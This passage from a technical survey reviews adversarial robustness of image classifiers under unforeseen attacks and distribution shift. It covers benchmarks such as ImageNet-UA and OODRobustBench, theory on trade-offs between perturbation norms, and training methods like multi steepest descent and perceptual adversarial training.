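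Pretraining also helps by itself. The original ConvNeXt scored 10.6%, while a later version that adds pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer scored 14.9% at the same size and 19.1% at a larger size. On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, an image-mixing method, raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%, compared with 15.0% for PixMix alone.

An average over eight attacks can depend heavily on one of them. DINOv2 scored 46.2% under the Kaleidoscope attack, while the adversarially trained ViT-base scored 8.1%. Excluding that attack reverses the order of the two models, with averages of 25.1% for DINOv2 and 28.3% for the ViT-base.

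The same problem affects the recommendation, in both versions of the paper, to use L2 training as the baseline. In the 2023 results, the ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks scored 39.7% against the JPEG attack, and the one trained against L∞ attacks scored 6.9%. Their averages over the other seven attacks are 10.2% and 10.4%, so the whole advantage of L2 training comes from JPEG. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when Kaufmann and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images, with a UA2 of 51.2% for L2 training and 51.5% for L∞.

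### OODRobustBench

ImageNet-UA changes the attack but not the source of the images. Li and colleagues designed OODRobustBench to test the same models under both threat shift and dataset shift. For dataset shift, it tests CIFAR-10 models on four new collections: two sets of fresh images from the original dataset's source, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. It tests ImageNet models on four different collections, including photographs chosen because other networks misclassify them and objects shown from unusual angles. It also applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to both datasets at five strengths each. There are 23 dataset shifts in total, and each model is tested on 19 of them.

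Li and colleagues averaged the results for the four new collections, averaged those for the corruptions, and then took the mean of the two, so each collection has almost four times the weight of one corruption. The attack on the shifted images uses the same norm and budget as in training. Testing one model takes 80 evaluations, too many for AutoAttack, so they used an attack that is about 32 times faster. Its results differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points on RobustBench's models.

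Under threat shift, the attack changes but the images still come from the ordinary test set. One of the six unforeseen attacks uses the training norm with a larger budget, and another uses a different norm. ReColor changes colours and StAdv bends shapes. The last two, PPGD and LPA, limit the change by a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person.

Of the 706 models, 396 trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks and 56 on ImageNet against L∞ attacks. The other 15 trained for other purposes, such as resisting corruptions. Li and colleagues took 187 models from published work and trained the rest themselves. The average losses of robust accuracy, in percentage points, were:

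| Training | Dataset shift | Threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 27 | 22 |

The 42-point loss partly reflects how much stronger the test attacks were than the training attacks. Models trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 were tested against L2 attacks of 1 and L∞ attacks of 8/255, which can reach an L2 size of about 1.7. The change was milder for models trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255, which were tested against L∞ attacks of 12/255 and L2 attacks of 0.5.

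The averages also combine large and small losses from different shifts. CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks lost 38 points on paintings and cartoons, 32 when the contrast changed and 30 in fog. Under Gaussian noise they lost 9 points on average, but one model lost 46, although three other versions of the same method did not have this problem. Two techniques for augmenting training images also led to sharp drops under noise, and Li and colleagues could not identify the cause.

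They also found that more robust models lose more under shift, and described this as diminishing returns. The leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1% when averaged over dataset and threat shift, while that of a fast-trained model near the bottom of their table fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. These are losses of about 31 and 18 points, but both models kept about 57% of their robust accuracy, so the stronger model's relative loss was no larger.

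### Predicting robustness under shift

A model's robust accuracy on ordinary test images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted ones well. For most of the dataset shifts, Li and colleagues found an R² above 0.9, meaning that a straight line relating the two accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models. On the OODRobustBench website, they note that RobustBench's earlier analysis had found such a trend for only three shifts, among 39 models with similar architectures. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute, since on CIFAR-10 it had no clear relationship with robust accuracy under shift.

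Developers may be able to estimate accuracy on shifted images without labelling them. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer on attacked images. This agreement on ordinary images predicted agreement on a fresh set of CIFAR-10 images with an R² of 0.99, and existing methods can estimate accuracy from such a trend.

Robustness is less predictable when the attack changes. Robustness in one norm predicts robustness at a larger budget or in another norm, with an R² above 0.7 in every setting, and L∞ robustness also predicts resistance to ReColor. But for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, L∞ robustness barely predicts robustness to LPA or StAdv, with an R² close to zero for both. A developer who raised L∞ robustness from 50% to 70% could therefore infer almost nothing about the model's robustness to those two attacks.

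Li and colleagues then extended each fitted line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy in the training setting. They read the result as the most that existing methods can achieve under shift:

| Training | Best model, ordinary test | Same model, dataset shift | Predicted ceiling | Same model, threat shift | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 70.7% | 44.4% | 66% | 35.8% | 52% |
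| CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0% | 60.8% | 71% | 36.7% | 35% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 59.8% | 23.6% | 43% | 29.9% | 52% |

Ceilings for individual shifts ranged from almost 0% to 100%. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in ordinary robust accuracy brought a gain of only about one point on foggy images.

### How far to trust the ceilings

The best CIFAR-10 model trained against L2 attacks has 36.7% robust accuracy under threat shift, which already exceeds one of the ceilings Li and colleagues predicted, 35%. A likely reason, given in their appendix, is that the published models and the generally weaker ones they trained themselves follow different lines in this setting, so a single line through both groups describes neither well.

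The other ceilings are extrapolated far beyond the data. The ImageNet line extends 40 points past the best model, and its slope depends on which models go into the fit. In one family of three ImageNet networks of increasing size, robust accuracy on shifted images rose by 0.72 points for each point gained on ordinary images, compared with about 0.49 for the overall line. Continuing at the family's rate would put the ceiling near 54% instead of 43%. Three networks are too few to establish a better estimate, but they show how sensitive the prediction is to the choice of models.

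The ceilings also depend on the scale of the axes. Li and colleagues fitted lines to the raw percentages, whereas earlier work on clean accuracy stretched the scale near 0% and 100% because the results then fall closer to a line. On a stretched scale, 100% is infinitely far away, so any rising line approaches 100% on both axes together and there is no ceiling.

The choice of scale matters less for realistic improvements than for perfect models. A straight line through the raw accuracies of the leading CIFAR-10 model and the fast-trained one predicts that a model with 90% robust accuracy on ordinary images would have 58% on shifted ones. A line drawn on the probit scale, a common transformation based on the normal distribution, predicts 66%. At 99%, the two predictions are 64% and 88%. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, current methods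 may never reach the range where the scales disagree most. On either scale, robust accuracy would remain much lower on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

Weak models may make the trends look straighter than they are. When Li and colleagues removed models with low clean and robust accuracy, R² declined considerably for noise, fog, frost, contrast and the paintings and cartoons. The remaining models were mostly published ones, which use a much wider variety of training methods. Narrowing the range of models tends to lower R² even when the underlying line is unchanged, so the decline doesn't prove that strong models depart from the trend. It does mean that the fit is least certain for strong models, and the ceilings are extrapolated from that end of the line. The main analysis also excluded the weakest models, leaving 557.

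Under dataset shift, the ceiling for existing methods largely holds even for methods that differ from the average. Extra data, larger networks and newer architectures mostly moved models along the line, not above it. For example, adding generated images to one CIFAR-10 model's training data raised its robust accuracy by 9.0 points on ordinary images and 6.9 on shifted ones. Defences trained on several attacks or on unusual ones did not clearly rise above the line under dataset shift either.

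Under threat shift, three methods did far better than the line predicts. Hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and weights, exceeded the prediction by 16.2 points. A method that increases the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified input exceeded it by 10.7 points, and one that combines a robust network with an ordinary one exceeded it by 9.4. The combined model already has 46.7% robust accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks, close to the supposed limit of 52%. Under dataset shift, all three methods were within about one point of the prediction.

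These exceptions still need to be tested with adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues compared their norm attack with AutoAttack, but used settings from earlier papers for ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA.

### Image domains absent from training

All the models in the main OODRobustBench analysis learned from a single dataset. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained on several kinds of images together and tested on a kind that the network had not seen, with the same classes throughout. In one collection, PACS, the kinds are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on an equal mix of clean and PGD-attacked images at an L∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at the same budget:

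| Images | Clean, seen domains | Attacked, seen domains | Clean, unseen domain | Attacked, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue from hospitals) | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

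Alhamoud and colleagues concluded that robustness generalises to unseen domains, and the first three rows support this. Much of the drop in robust accuracy in those rows occurred because the images were harder to classify even without an attack. On PACS, for instance, the network kept 82% of its clean accuracy under attack in the seen domains and 75% in the unseen one. The declines on OfficeHome and VLCS were similarly small.

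TerraIncognita is a clear exception. The PGD-trained network classified only 27.5% of clean images correctly at a new camera location, and almost none of those remained correct under attack. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, which was 44.1% for an ordinarily trained network. TRADES did little better than PGD training, with 5.5% robust accuracy.

When an adversarially trained tumour detector was tested on tissue images from an unseen hospital, its accuracy fell by four points on clean images and by 22 points under attack. A developer who tested only on clean images would have missed the larger drop. At the new hospital, the detector still reached 61.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.1% for an ordinarily trained network, and its clean accuracy was only about two points below that network's.

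In all five collections, networks trained with TRADES were more robust than those trained with PGD, in both the seen domains and the unseen one. This agrees with Li and colleagues' trend, though it compares only two training methods. Both methods gave lower clean accuracy in the unseen domain than ordinary training did. The perturbation budget was small, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, although Alhamoud and colleagues report similar trends at 4/255.

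The researchers repeated part of the study with certificates instead of attacks. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. This gives a distance within which the prediction provably can't change. On PACS, the average certified distance was only about 6% shorter in unseen domains than in seen ones. Certified accuracy fell about four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS.

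Alhamoud and colleagues found that FID, which measures statistical similarity between sets of images, didn't predict how much certified robustness would be lost on a new domain. Photographs were the least similar to the other three PACS domains, yet when photographs were the unseen domain, certified distances were longer than on the training images. Four domains are not much evidence, and photographs may not have been new to these networks if they started from the same ImageNet weights as in the attack experiments.

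## Why robustness to one perturbation set may not cover another

In most of these experiments, training against one perturbation set gave some protection against other sets, but sometimes very little. Deep networks are too complicated for us to explain exactly why. For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows exactly what an attacker can achieve in each norm, and this result explains part of the pattern.

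### Attacks on a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b gives an input x the score w·x + b and outputs the sign of the score. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the largest reduction depends on the norm that limits δ:

- With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can change every input value by ε. Changing value i lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so the total reduction is ε‖w‖₁, as for logistic regression.
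- With an L1 budget, the attacker has a fixed total amount of change to distribute. The best choice is to spend it all on the value with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖∞.
- With an L2 budget, the best perturbation is parallel to w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

All three are cases of one formula, in which 1/p + 1/q = 1:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)=y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$$

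The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual.

Suppose two classifiers, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½), both have a margin of 1 on the same input. The table gives their margins under three attacks, along with those of a third classifier whose weights are the average of the first two:

| Weights | Clean | L∞, budget 0.6 | L1, budget 1.2 | L2, budget 0.6 |
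|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (¾, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

The classifier that uses a single value resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and the one that spreads its weights evenly does the reverse. Testing only with L2 attacks would show no difference between them. The averaged classifier is right under all three attacks, so a classifier need not have either weakness.

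The contrast grows with the number of inputs. Among linear classifiers whose weights have an L2 norm of 1, one that spreads its weight evenly across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times more sensitive to L∞ attacks than one that uses a single value, and about 55 times less sensitive to L1 attacks. Training a linear classifier against L∞ attacks therefore favours concentrated weights, while training against L1 attacks favours spreading them out. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh credit Demontis and colleagues with showing this trade-off for linear classifiers, and prove that no classifier of any kind can resist both attacks in an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues.

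### A problem in which no classifier resists both attacks

The problem has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has d + 1 values:

1. The strong value, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, where p₀ is at least 0.5.
2. The weak values, x₁ to x_d, are independent and normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d for some constant α, so each weak value contains very little information about the class.

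Suppose d is 10,000, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95, which makes η equal to 0.02. A classifier that outputs the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can't change that sign, but an L1 attack with a budget of 2 can move x₀ from +1 to −1. A second classifier outputs the sign of the sum of the weak values. For class +1 this sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time. The same L1 attack lowers the sum by only 2, but the L∞ attack lowers each of the 10,000 values by 0.04, which brings the average sum down to −200.

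Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rates under L∞ attacks of size 2η and L1 attacks of size 2 average at least 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an average error of 50%. Union accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the classifier withstands both attacks, therefore can't exceed 50%.

The main step of the proof is to find two attacks that produce the same inputs from opposite classes. The L∞ attacker shifts every weak value by 2η towards the wrong class, and the L1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀. Consider an input whose strong value is typical of class +1 and whose weak values are typical of class −1. It could come from class +1 after the L∞ attack or from class −1 after the L1 attack, and its distribution is identical in both cases. If a classifier outputs +1 on a share p of such inputs, it is right on a share p of the first group and 1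 − p of the second. Let r be the share of +1 answers on the reverse combination, with a strong value typical of −1 and weak values typical of +1. The accuracies are then

$$\text{under }L_\infty:\ \tfrac12(1+p-r),\qquad \text{under }L_1:\ \tfrac12(1+r-p)$$

and they always add up to 1. More training data, a larger network or a better algorithm would make no difference.

The result applies to every classifier, but only on this artificial data and with perturbation budgets at least this large. At these sizes, each attack is just strong enough to make part of the input look exactly like the other class. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

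The theorem also extends beyond norm-bounded attacks. In a variant of the problem, the values form a grid and the attacker can rotate or shift it slightly, which moves the strong value to one of N positions. A classifier that ignores those positions resists the movement but must rely on the weak values, which an L∞ attack can reverse. With N = 49 (shifts of up to three pixels in each direction), separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% under each attack, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

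### Attacks that mix two norms

An attacker can also combine perturbation types on the same input, for example by using two-thirds of an L∞ budget and one-third of an L1 budget. Against a linear classifier, this works no better than the stronger attack alone, because it lowers the margin by a weighted average of the reductions the two attacks would each achieve at full budget.

A non-linear classifier can resist each attack separately and still fail when an attacker mixes them. In the same artificial problem with α = 2, d of at least 200 and p₀ about 0.977, Tramèr and Boneh changed the budgets to 1.5η in L∞ and 3 in L1. They constructed a classifier with at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks for each input. It multiplies the sum of the weak values by 2/√d, adds three times the sign of x₀ and outputs the sign of the result, so even a large change to x₀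 has a limited effect. But an attacker who mixes the two can use an L1 change of 1 to set x₀ to zero and an L∞ change of η to bring the average of every weak value to zero. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than chance.

On real images, mixtures of L∞ and L1 changes were only slightly stronger than the separate attacks. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against both, accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker chose one and 58.0% when the attacker mixed them. This fits the linear case and suggests that the network was close to linear near most test images. Mixing lowered accuracy more for a network trained against L∞ attacks and rotations with shifts, from 65.7% to 56.0%. Robustness to each attack in a list may therefore not extend to their combinations.

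### How strong the conflict is in trained networks

The CIFAR-10 experiments also show a much milder conflict than the theorem. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and 2,000/255 in L1. A network trained only against L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under them and 16.4% under L1 attacks. One trained only against L1 attacks had 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L∞, with a union accuracy of 53.1%. Always giving the same answer would score 10%, so one network can have substantial robustness in both norms. The theorem treats the two attacks symmetrically, so it cannot explain why L1 training carried over so much better than L∞ training.

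On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found a mechanism behind the failure to generalise across perturbation types. A network trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, had 91.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but 12.1% under L1 attacks with a budget of 10 and 11.3% under L2 attacks with a budget of 2. Some of its first-layer filters output zero until a pixel rose above 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L∞ attack within the budget could not activate the filters at those pixels. An L1 or L2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and push them past the threshold.

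These thresholds also mask gradients, because a small change to a black pixel has no effect on the filters. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD, but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. Someone who tested only with PGD would have concluded that L∞ training gave good L2 robustness.

### What guarantees in L1 and L∞ imply

Robustness in both L1 and L∞ does imply some robustness in the norms between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, started from a classifier whose answer provably stays the same under any L1 change up to ε₁ and any L∞ change up to ε∞. They assumed that neither perturbation set contains the other. A change outside both sets must alter at least one value by more than ε∞ and have a total absolute size above ε₁. Its L2 size is smallest when one value changes by ε∞ and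 the other d − 1 values share the rest of the total equally. The answer therefore also stays the same under every L2 change smaller than

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

This holds for any classifier, including a deep network. The averaged classifier from the earlier table had a positive margin at budgets of 0.6 in L∞ and 1.2 in L1. With d = 4, the formula guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change under perturbations up to an L2 size of 0.69.

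For a linear classifier the guarantee is stronger. If the score is positive at two points, it is positive everywhere on the straight line between them. Robustness on the two perturbation sets therefore extends to their convex hull, which contains all the mixtures of their points. The guaranteed L2 size becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-a+a^2}}$$

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. In the example the ratio is 2 and a is zero, so the guarantee rises to about 0.85. The true distance to the decision boundary is 1.15, because the formula uses only the two budgets and not the weights.

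The stronger guarantee matters most for inputs with many values, because it does not shrink as the number of values, d, grows. For CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2 in L1 and 2/255 in L∞, the general formula gives an L2 guarantee of about 0.037, while the linear formula gives 0.125. The non-linear classifier that failed under mixed attacks shows why the linear formula can't hold for every classifier.

Croce and Hein could still use it for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a linear function of the image plus a constant. Their training method therefore adds a penalty when a switching point or decision boundary comes too close to a training image, measured in both L1 and L∞ distance.

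On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L∞, the method certified 35.4% of the test images against all three. Accuracy under the attacks tried was 36.2%, so the true union accuracy on those images lies between the two figures. Clean accuracy was only 53.0%. A network trained with another method to be certifiable only in L∞ had a certified union accuracy of zero, although it still classified 48.1% of the images correctly under the attacks.

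Croce and Hein's result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it assumes robustness in both L1 and L∞, which no classifier can achieve in the artificial problem at the stated budgets. The result does not cover attacks outside the Lp norms, such as rotations or changes of colour.

### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

A defender may not know which perturbations to expect. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied how much access to the attacker a learner needs in that case. An example based on their proof has 1,025 points in a row. The only clean inputs are the leftmost point, labelled +1, and the rightmost, labelled −1, and they are equally likely. The attacker can move the left input to any point before a hidden cut in the row, and the right input to any point after it.

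A classifier is fully robust only if its prediction changes exactly at the cut. If it changes anywhere else, the attacker succeeds on at least one of the two inputs, so the robust error is at least 50%. More clean data does not help, because the data always consist of the same two labelled points. A learner with no access to the attacker has to guess which of 1,024 possible cuts is correct.

Montasser and colleagues therefore gave the learner a perfect attack oracle. For any classifier and labelled example, the oracle either returns an adversarial example or confirms that none exists. In the row of points, the learner can start with a cut in the middle and use each adversarial example to rule out half of the remaining cuts, so ten adversarial examples are enough. Their lower bound for this case is five queries, even if the learner knows the exact distribution of clean inputs.

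If the row is a continuous line, there are infinitely many possible cuts, and no fixed number of queries is always enough. Montasser and colleagues proved that a class of classifiers is robustly learnable with a perfect oracle, whatever the perturbation set, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct label after each. Cuts on a continuous line have infinite Littlestone dimension, but they are learnable if the learner has full knowledge of the perturbation set.

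The simplest of their algorithms resembles adversarial training:

1. Ask the oracle to attack the current classifier on each training example.
2. Whenever it returns an adversarial example, give that example and its correct label to a learner with a known limit on its mistakes.
3. Repeat until the oracle finds nothing on a full pass through the training data.

If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the limit on mistakes ensures that the process ends. With enough training examples, the resulting classifier is also robust on most new inputs from the same source. Ordinary adversarial training lacks both a perfect attack and a learner with a useful limit on its mistakes. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that adversarial training generalises even to future attacks from the same PGD algorithm.

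Their theorems cover a network stored on a computer, but the resulting limits are far too large to be useful. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 320 million possible settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 320 million. A learner that meets this limit by ruling out half of the remaining settings after each mistake would be impossible to run.

The guarantee is weaker with an imperfect attack such as PGD. Montasser and colleagues showed that if a learner keeps a classifier once it has withstood enough attacks, that classifier will probably withstand future attacks by the same algorithm. A stronger algorithm searching the same perturbation set might still defeat it.

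A learner who can keep updating the classifier after deployment has a broader guarantee. If the learner sees every successful attack and its correct label, the total number of successes can't exceed the Littlestone dimension of the hypothesis class, even if the attacker changes methods. This again assumes that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

Partial knowledge of the perturbation set can also be enough. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) considered a learner who knows a collection of possible sets but not which one the attacker will use. They showed that this knowledge, combined with a perfect attack oracle, makes some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension learnable. For some classes the learner needs no queries, but the classifier must then be allowed to abstain on some inputs.

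Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that defenders should plan to update a trained network quickly when a new attack appears. They cite tests of existing defences against a wide range of attacks, including unforeseen ones. The best defence had only 3.3% accuracy under the attack that damaged it most.

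## Training for several attacks or unknown ones

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can train against all of them. With k perturbation sets, S₁ to S_k, the two simplest objectives use the average or the maximum of the k attacked losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\ \max_{x'\in S_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

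The maximum corresponds to union accuracy, because one successful attack is enough to make an image count as wrong. The average and maximum objectives both require running every attack on every batch. With three ten-step attacks, an update takes 33 passes for the average and about 31 for the maximum. Picking one attack at random for each batch reduces this to 11.

### Multi steepest descent

In average and maximum training, each attack searches its own perturbation set and ignores the others. Maini and colleagues instead built one perturbation from all the norms together, a method they called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD

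1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current point,
2. takes the steepest step in each norm and projects each result onto that norm's perturbation set, and
3. keeps whichever result has the highest loss.

For the two-pixel classifier with the score 20 − 3a − b, an L∞ step of 4 lowers the score by 16 and an L1 step of 6 lowers it by 18, so MSD would take the L1 step. The candidate steps are all computed from the same gradient, so each iteration needs one backward pass and a forward pass for each norm.

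Maini and colleagues trained networks against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST:

| Dataset and training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
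| MNIST, maximum | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, average | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with MSD had three times the union accuracy of the network trained only against L∞ attacks, which had 15.6%. The MSD network's accuracy under L∞ attacks was only 2.7 points lower, so the conflict between norms in the impossibility theorem caused little loss of accuracy here.

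Maximum training would solve the right problem if PGD always found the worst point in each set, so its low scores suggest that the separate searches are too weak. On MNIST, nearly all the networks had more than 50% union accuracy under gradient attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced it sharply. The networks trained on the average or maximum had learned gradient-masking filters like those Tramèr and Boneh found after L∞ training. MSD also depended less on tuning. About 40% of the settings tried on MNIST gave MSD a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% gave maximum training more than 40%. Maini and colleagues tested on 1,000 images without AutoAttack, so stronger attacks might lower all these figures.

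### Choosing one attack at a time

Random choice saves the most computation but can fail badly. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞, L2, StAdv (which bends shapes) and ReColor (which changes colours). Union accuracy was 21.4% with the maximum loss, 14.7% with the average and 0.7% with random choice. The network trained with random choice was 1.2% accurate under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained against StAdv alone.

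Random choice works much better for fine-tuning a network that is already robust. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, compared it with their own method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling. They treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The estimated payoff of attack v, written R_v, has two parts. One is how fast the loss under v has been falling over its recent uses. The other is how much the losses under other attacks fell while v was in use. The method picks attacks with a probability proportional to

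$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

multiplied by an importance weight that the trainer sets. N_v is the number of times the method has picked v, and N is the total for all attacks. The square root favours attacks it has rarely picked, and α sets how strongly it favours those with high payoffs.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks for ten epochs on 21 attacks. These were L∞, L2, L1, the perceptual attack PPGD and 17 distortions from the 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, and the times are averages over three datasets:

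| Fine-tuning | Clean | Weighted average under attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90% | 33.51% | 0 |
| Random choice | 84.62% | 51.41% | 2,387 |
| Average loss | 84.56% | 51.46% | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 47,824 |
| Calibrated Adversarial Sampling | 85.26% | 51.79% | 2,408 |

PCGrad also runs every attack on every batch, but it removes the conflicting parts of their gradients before updating the weights. The twentyfold saving comes from using one attack at a time, so choosing attacks at random achieves it too. The bandit adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about one standard deviation between runs. It helps more on SVHN, where it reached 57.8%, compared with 55.9% for random choice. These figures are averages, with the three norm attacks carrying half the weight on CIFAR-10, so they could hide a failure against one particular attack.

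The paper's current experiments test on the same attacks used in fine-tuning. These attacks are new only to the original network, so the results don't establish robustness to other attacks, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender who can't list the attacks could try to train against every change that people would not notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated it with a learned image distance called LPIPS. A neural network processes both images, and a function φ normalises the activations of its layers and joins them into one long vector. The distance and the training objective are

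$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The perturbation set is still a ball, but it limits the change in the activations instead of the pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the LPIPS distance by showing people pairs of original and altered images and asking whether they were different. When computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, the distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

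Returning an image to this set after each step is difficult, because the set has no simple shape. The training attack, Fast-LPA, therefore maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), and accepts that some images will end up outside the budget. Perceptual training takes about a quarter as long as average or maximum training on the four attacks. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with φ taken either from AlexNet or from the classifier itself:

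| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Maximum of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

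Perceptual training with AlexNet had the highest union accuracy, although it used none of the four attacks, and it resisted StAdv better than training on StAdv did. Its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than that of L∞ training, and its accuracy against L∞ attacks was 20 points lower. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a JPEG attack added, the best perceptually trained network had 32.5% union accuracy and the L2-trained one had 12.3%.

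Laidlaw and colleagues explain the breadth of this protection by showing that attacks that are about equally noticeable to people have similar LPIPS distances but very different L∞ and L2 sizes. An L∞ or L2 budget large enough to cover all of these attacks would be too large for training to work well.

This explanation also means that the attacks were unforeseen only in a limited sense. Nearly every image that was vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks was also vulnerable to LPA, the full-strength perceptual attack. Perceptual training may therefore work because its perturbation set already covers most of the test attacks, rather than because robustness spreads to unrelated ones. Clearly visible changes, such as a patch stuck onto the image, are outside the set. Robustness within the set was also low, since LPA reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8%.

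### Reducing the variation of features

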